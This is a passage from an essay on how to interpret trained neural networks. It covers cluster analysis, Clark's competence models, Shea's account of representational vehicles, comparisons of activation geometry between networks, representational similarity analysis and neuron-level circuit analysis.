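| Why does this network get an exception right? | Activations and the weights after the layer |
| What will damage to this unit do? | The unit's activations and the weights after it, or a run with the unit switched off |
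| What will the network do next? | Transitions between states |
| What will more training change? | The weights, the errors and the learning rule |
| Do two networks work in the same way? | Matching interventions on both |

The description to work on first isn't always the most important one. We usually need to know what a system does before we can tell which of its details matter. McClamrock points out that someone who thought the heart's function was to make noise would study the resonance of its chambers and the sounds of its valves. Clusters can help even an analyst whose question is about a single unit, because they suggest which inputs to compare when switching that unit off.

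He also warns that a part's function depends on its surroundings. In a carburettor, the same air valve is a choke if it sits above the fuel jets and a throttle if it sits below them. Clusters also depend on their surroundings in this way. Two networks may both group "cat" with "dog", but the groups have different functions if one layer feeds a grammar task and the other feeds a task about pets.

### Clark's competence models

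In *Connectionism, competence, and explanation* (1990), the philosopher Andy Clark places cluster analysis between describing the function a network computes and describing the details of how it computes it. He starts from competence models, which describe the abstract structure of a solution to a problem. They specify more than the function but less than a particular procedure. He argues that their purpose is to pick out an equivalence class of processing strategies, so that psychologists can explain things by what the strategies have in common.

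Three people can add 47 and 38 in different ways and still compute the same function. One adds the units, writes 5, carries 1 and then adds the tens. Another adds 40 and 30, then 7 and 8, and then adds the two results. The third counts up from 47, one at a time. A competence model in which tens and units are treated separately is true of the first two people and false of the third, and it doesn't distinguish between the first two people's procedures.

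Classical cognitive science expected the actual processing to depend on knowledge of the competence theory, whether explicit or tacit. Connectionism breaks this link, and Clark discusses two ways to describe what replaces it:

- On the "Newtonian" account, due to Paul Smolensky, the classical theory describes an idealised part of the network's behaviour. The network doesn't contain the theory, much as planets don't consult Newton's laws.
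- On the "rogue" account, there are two systems, or two aspects of one system, and one of them does embody the knowledge in the theory.

Thornton quotes Clark as calling a fully interpreted cluster analysis "the nearest connectionist analogue" to a classical competence theory. The comparison makes sense because copies of NETtalk had different weights but similar trees, so a tree picks out a class of networks and leaves their details open. Bullinaria's reading network also fits the Newtonian account well, since its tree followed the general rule for vowels but missed the exceptions the network had learned.

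But the analogue is weaker than a classical competence theory in two respects. First, a classical theorist can write the theory before building a program to fit it, whereas a connectionist has to train the network before there is anything to cluster. Second, a grammar contains rules as well as categories. Elman's tree puts "boy" with the nouns and "chase" with the verbs, but it doesn't contain the rule that "boys" takes "chase" and "boy" takes "chases". The analyst has to add transitions or trajectories to capture that rule, so the tree is closer to a competence theory's vocabulary than to the whole theory.

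Thornton objects that the text statistics explain such trees. He notes that Finch and Chater had in effect supplied a theory of what Elman's networks compute, without reference to how they compute it. That theory succeeds as a general description, and it is disappointing only to someone who hoped the tree would reveal something particular to neural networks.

### Shea's four requirements

Shea wanted to know which states of a network do the representing. He set four requirements for a description of these states, which he calls the vehicles of content. It should

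- ignore the details of particular activation patterns and weights,
- still describe a property of the network that could be the mechanism behind its performance,
- apply to other networks trained on the same problem, and
- help to explain why the network gets new inputs right.

The second requirement favours a specific description, while the first and third favour a general one. Weights are too specific, and the input–output function leaves out the mechanism. The usual candidate at the time was the single hidden unit, but Shea thinks it fails too. A typical unit responds to varied inputs, so its content is a long list joined by "or". Such lists rarely match between networks, and adding a unit changes the content of every pattern in the layer.

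Shea proposes instead that clusters are the vehicles. He compares them with voltage ranges in a computer, where anything between 0 and 1.4 volts might count as 0 and anything higher as 1. A programmer can ignore the exact voltage. He admits the comparison is inexact, because later layers of a network may respond to an input's position within its cluster. In that case, he says, we need a second, finer level of description.

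#### The argument from new inputs

Shea's argument depends mainly on the fourth requirement. A trained network often responds correctly to new inputs, and researchers have found that the activations for these inputs often fall into existing clusters. The new inputs have different codes from all the training inputs, so their codes alone can't explain the correct responses. Shea concludes that the new inputs must share some task-relevant property with the training inputs, and that the network must be tracking this property by means of the cluster.

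This gives him a definition of content. Activation in a cluster represents that the current input has a certain property, namely the one that

1. the inputs in that cluster have in common,
2. distinguishes them from the inputs in other clusters, and
3. is causally or constitutively relevant to what the network's outputs represent.

In NETtalk, the property might be that the letter stands for a vowel. The third condition excludes artificial properties such as "red or blue or green or yellow", which red inputs share but which wouldn't explain anything. The definition also allows for mistakes. If a new input falls in the vowel cluster but stands for a consonant, the hidden layer has misrepresented it, and the output will usually be wrong too.

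Failures can be as informative as successes. Shea describes an unpublished case, taken from Clark, in which researchers trained a network to detect camouflaged tanks in photographs. The network worked on the original photographs but failed on new ones. All the original tank pictures had been taken in the morning and the others in the afternoon, and the network had learned to detect the difference in light. This explanation refers to a property of the photographs, and Shea thinks explanations of success should also refer to such properties.

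He built the definition only on clusters of correctly classified inputs. This is reasonable for explaining success, but it leaves out a useful test: an analyst can put the misclassified inputs back and check whether they lie in the wrong clusters more often than correctly classified ones do. If they don't, the clusters probably don't explain the network's errors, and they may not explain its correct classifications either.

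#### Does talk of content add anything?

Some philosophers doubted that representation explains much in connectionist networks. William Ramsey raised the question in 1997. The weights and activations already determine every output, so there may seem to be nothing left for representational content to explain. Daniel Haybron argued in 2000 that the input–output function reveals too little about the hidden layer to settle what it represents. He also discussed how hard it is to say that one learned item caused an answer and the rest did not, since a network stores everything it has learned in the same weights. He thought explanations that appeal to stored information could survive this difficulty.

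Shea accepts that a description without content can predict how the network will respond to any input, but he thinks it can't explain why those responses are *correct* for new inputs, since correctness depends on the world outside the network. He replies that the causal worry applies equally to any description above the level of basic physics, including talk of human beliefs. He argued for representation in these networks again in *Content and its vehicles in connectionist systems* (2007).

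His reply to Ramsey's kind of doubt shows convincingly that an explanation of generalisation needs to refer to properties of the inputs, but it doesn't show that only clusters can represent those properties. Bullinaria's network did well on invented words, yet it distinguished "pint" from "tint" by a difference within a cluster.

Shea proposed a remedy for such cases, which he calls processing topography analysis. The analyst finds where in activation space a small movement makes a large difference to the next layer, then draws cluster boundaries there. This makes the description more specific, because it now depends on the next layer's weights, and probably more accurate about what the network does.

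#### Two predictions

Shea suggests testing the theory by removing a cluster's direction from the layer's activations. Accuracy should then fall to chance on inputs in that cluster and stay largely the same on the rest. Later researchers ran similar tests on language models, and the results don't fully match this prediction. In the RoBERTa test on film reviews, for example, accuracy fell far below chance.

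His other prediction is that a unit can be removed without loss if it plays no significant part in any cluster. He cites Mozer and Smolensky, who in 1989 deleted the units that mattered least to performance, retrained the network, and found that it generalised better. But they didn't use clusters to choose the units, and clusters are the wrong guide to the effects of damage because a unit can matter without affecting them. The harder of the two features in Lampinen and colleagues' 32-digit network, for instance, didn't show up in the clusters. If a single unit had carried that feature, Shea's rule would have allowed an analyst to delete it, and the network would have lost half its task.

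### Fodor and Lepore on comparing meanings

Shea's third requirement, that the description apply to other networks, had been in dispute since the early 1990s. Paul Churchland proposed that the content of a network's state depends on the state's position in activation space. At first he took each unit to stand for a feature, so a position was a combination of features.

Jerry Fodor and Ernie Lepore objected that treating every unit as a dimension of meaning makes it impossible to compare networks of different sizes. A network with an extra unit would have an extra dimension, so none of its states could mean the same as a state in the smaller network. In their example, "wet and potable" doesn't have the same content as "wet and potable and H2O".

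#### Laakso and Cottrell's colour networks

The experiments that changed the debate came from Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell, and Shea describes them in detail. They trained networks to sort 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. The networks had between 1 and 10 hidden units. The samples came in four different codes, which needed 96, 12, 5 and 1 input units. After training, Laakso and Cottrell

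1. ran all the samples through each network again and recorded the hidden activations,
2. calculated the distance between every two samples, which for 627 samples makes 196,251 distances,
3. ranked the pairs from closest to farthest, and
4. compared the rankings of two networks with a score that runs from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones.

Because the score uses only ranks, it doesn't matter if one network's activations are ten times as large as another's.

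The scores were high for every pair of networks, except when one had fewer than three hidden units. Comparing the input codes in the same way did not give high scores. This control is important because an untrained layer tends to preserve the distances between its inputs, so networks with different codes would probably not have matched without training.

The result doesn't hold for every task and training method. Shea mentions work by Dawson and colleagues in which networks trained on the same task developed quite different arrangements.

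#### Similar arrangements and similar contents

In 1998 Churchland adopted the new measure and changed his theory so that a point's content depended on its position relative to other meaningful points and on its causal relations to features of the environment. A year later, Fodor and Lepore repeated their argument that layers with different numbers of units can't share contents. They added that contents can't be similar unless it is possible for contents to be identical.

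Shea answers the first argument by giving up the assumption behind it. If clusters carry the content, the number of units doesn't matter, because layers of 5 and 10 units can form the same clusters. He grants the second argument but thinks it harmless. Two networks with the same architecture and starting weights, trained on the same inputs in the same order, would score exactly 1. Identity is therefore possible in principle, though we only need similarity in practice.

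Shea doesn't accept the measure as a definition of same content, because two networks could get a low score even though their clusters represent the same colours. Both might have a cluster for red and a cluster for blue but place them differently relative to the other clusters. Francisco Calvo Garzón had used this possibility as an objection to Churchland. Shea concludes only that a high score is sufficient for shared content but not necessary. Townsend (2023) returns to colour-classifying networks and compares three ways of assigning content: by clusters, by polytopes (flat-sided regions of activation space), and by structural resemblance.

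Shea considers only networks with the same task and samples. Without that restriction I would question even the sufficiency, and the restriction may not be enough.

Suppose one network detects tanks and another detects morning light. All the tank pictures in the original set were taken in the morning, so both networks could give the same answers and form the same two clusters on that set, even though the clusters represent different things. Showing the difference would take a different kind of photograph, such as one of a tank in the afternoon.

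### Representational similarity analysis

Neuroscientists have a closely related method, which they use far more widely. *Representational similarity analysis* (2008) addresses the problem of matching a model's units to brain measurements such as single-cell recordings or the small volumes of tissue in a brain scan. There is no obvious way to pair them up. The method avoids the problem by comparing distances:

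1. Present the same inputs to both systems and record the responses.
2. For each system, make a table of the distances between the responses to every two inputs.
3. Calculate the correlation between the two tables.

This description is more specific than a cluster analysis because it keeps the distances, which a tree distorts and a partition discards. Like clustering, it doesn't record which unit is which.

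Some researchers want an even more general description. Lin and Kriegeskorte (2024), in *The topology and geometry of neural representations*, propose measures that move from geometry towards topology, the features of a shape that survive stretching and bending. They want a description that ignores noise and quirks of individual brains but still distinguishes regions with different functions. Brown and Farivar, in *The topology of representational geometry*, argue that the usual comparison of distances can't capture the shape of the whole space. Topology describes loops well, such as the one the days of the week form in Llama.

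The number of similarity measures has itself become a problem. The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics* calls the literature "hopelessly replete with competing methods" and asks how measuring similarity could improve our understanding of mechanism.

#### How different systems get the same distances

A small example shows why that question is hard. Two systems each receive objects described by two numbers. System 1 passes the numbers on unchanged. System 2 scales every vector to length 1, so it keeps the direction and loses the size. We test them on two sets of four objects:

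| Set | Objects | Correlation between the systems' distances |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First | (0, 5), (3, 4), (4, 3), (5, 0) | 1.00 |
| Second | (1, 0), (0, 1), (5, 0), (0, 5) | 0.19 |

All the objects in the first set have length 5, so System 2 just divides every distance by five, and the two systems have the same dendrogram except for its scale. In the second set, System 2 gives (1, 0) and (5, 0) identical responses, while in System 1 they are 4 apart and (1, 0) is closest to (0, 1). An analyst who had only the first set could not tell the systems apart.

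Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022) built a richer version of this case in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*. Similarity depended on the straight-line distance between inputs in one of their systems, and only on the angle between them in the other. Without any change to either system, their tables were highly correlated for a set of birds and bicycles, which the researchers call a mimic effect, but had a low correlation for a set of dogs and aeroplanes, which they call a modulation effect.

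They then found both effects in comparisons that used recordings from primate and human brains. They also argue that mimicry is likely in practice, because standard image sets have a hierarchy of categories. If animals differ from vehicles in shape, texture and colour, a system that uses only texture and one that uses only shape can arrange the images in much the same way. Dujmović and colleagues acknowledge that many researchers use "similar representations" as shorthand for similar distances, but they are concerned about researchers going further and inferring similar mechanisms.

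Because of the modulation effect, an analyst comparing two networks should first list the features that each might be using and include inputs on which those features conflict, such as a vehicle with an animal's texture. A high correlation on these inputs is much better evidence that the networks use the same features than a high correlation on thousands of ordinary inputs, but it covers only the features on the list.

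Together with Braun and colleagues' result, this means that distances are an unreliable way to compare systems. They can differ between networks that compute the same function and be the same in systems that work differently.

#### A general description that includes causes

A mechanism may also be described without using the weights. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, use a theory of causation to define when a system carries out a given computation. The analyst matches each step of the proposed computation to some part of the network's activity. If changing that part alters the later results in the way the proposed computation implies, the match is causal and not just a resemblance.

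Two networks with different weights can pass the same test, so this kind of description is general too. The test also rules out clusters that only look good. In the four-input example, a two-step account that first groups the inputs into {a,c} and {b,d} would fail because swapping a for c changes the network's answer, while one that first groups them into {a,b} and {c,d} would pass. This is the standard to aim for when asking whether two networks work in the same way. It takes more effort than comparing distances, since the analyst needs a proposed computation and has to intervene in both networks.

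### The case for individual neurons

Shea gave up on single units partly because they seemed to respond to unrelated inputs. Recent work on neurons in language models challenges that reason. "Neurons" here means only the units inside a transformer's layers that have an activation function.

One mathematical reason to take these units seriously is that an activation function acts on each unit separately. Suppose two units receive the sums 1 and −1. A rectified linear function turns them into 1 and 0. If we first rotate the sums by 45 degrees, they become about 1.41 and 0, the function doesn't change them, and rotating back gives 1 and −1. The function's effect therefore depends on which axes it is applied along. A description based on distances can't reflect this, because rotating a layer's activations leaves the distances between them unchanged. The argument doesn't apply to the vectors that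 a transformer passes from layer to layer, which many cluster analyses use.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons are as sparse a basis as the features learned by sparse autoencoders, meaning that an explanation in terms of neurons needs no more parts. They then traced which neurons are responsible for a behaviour using gradients, which estimate how much a small change in each neuron would change the output. An analyst who can do this doesn't need to train an autoencoder first, and can predict directly what switching off a given neuron would do.

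This work weakens Shea's complaint about jumbled contents but doesn't remove it, because a neuron that matters for one behaviour may still respond to unrelated inputs elsewhere. It doesn't help meet his third requirement, because a neuron with a clear role in one model may have no counterpart in a retrained copy. *Convergent Learning* found that some features appear in one network and not in another. This is acceptable to someone who wants to repair or monitor one particular model, but someone who wants to explain why a whole family of models makes the same mistake first has to show that the neurons correspond across the family, or else use distances, clusters or a shared computation.
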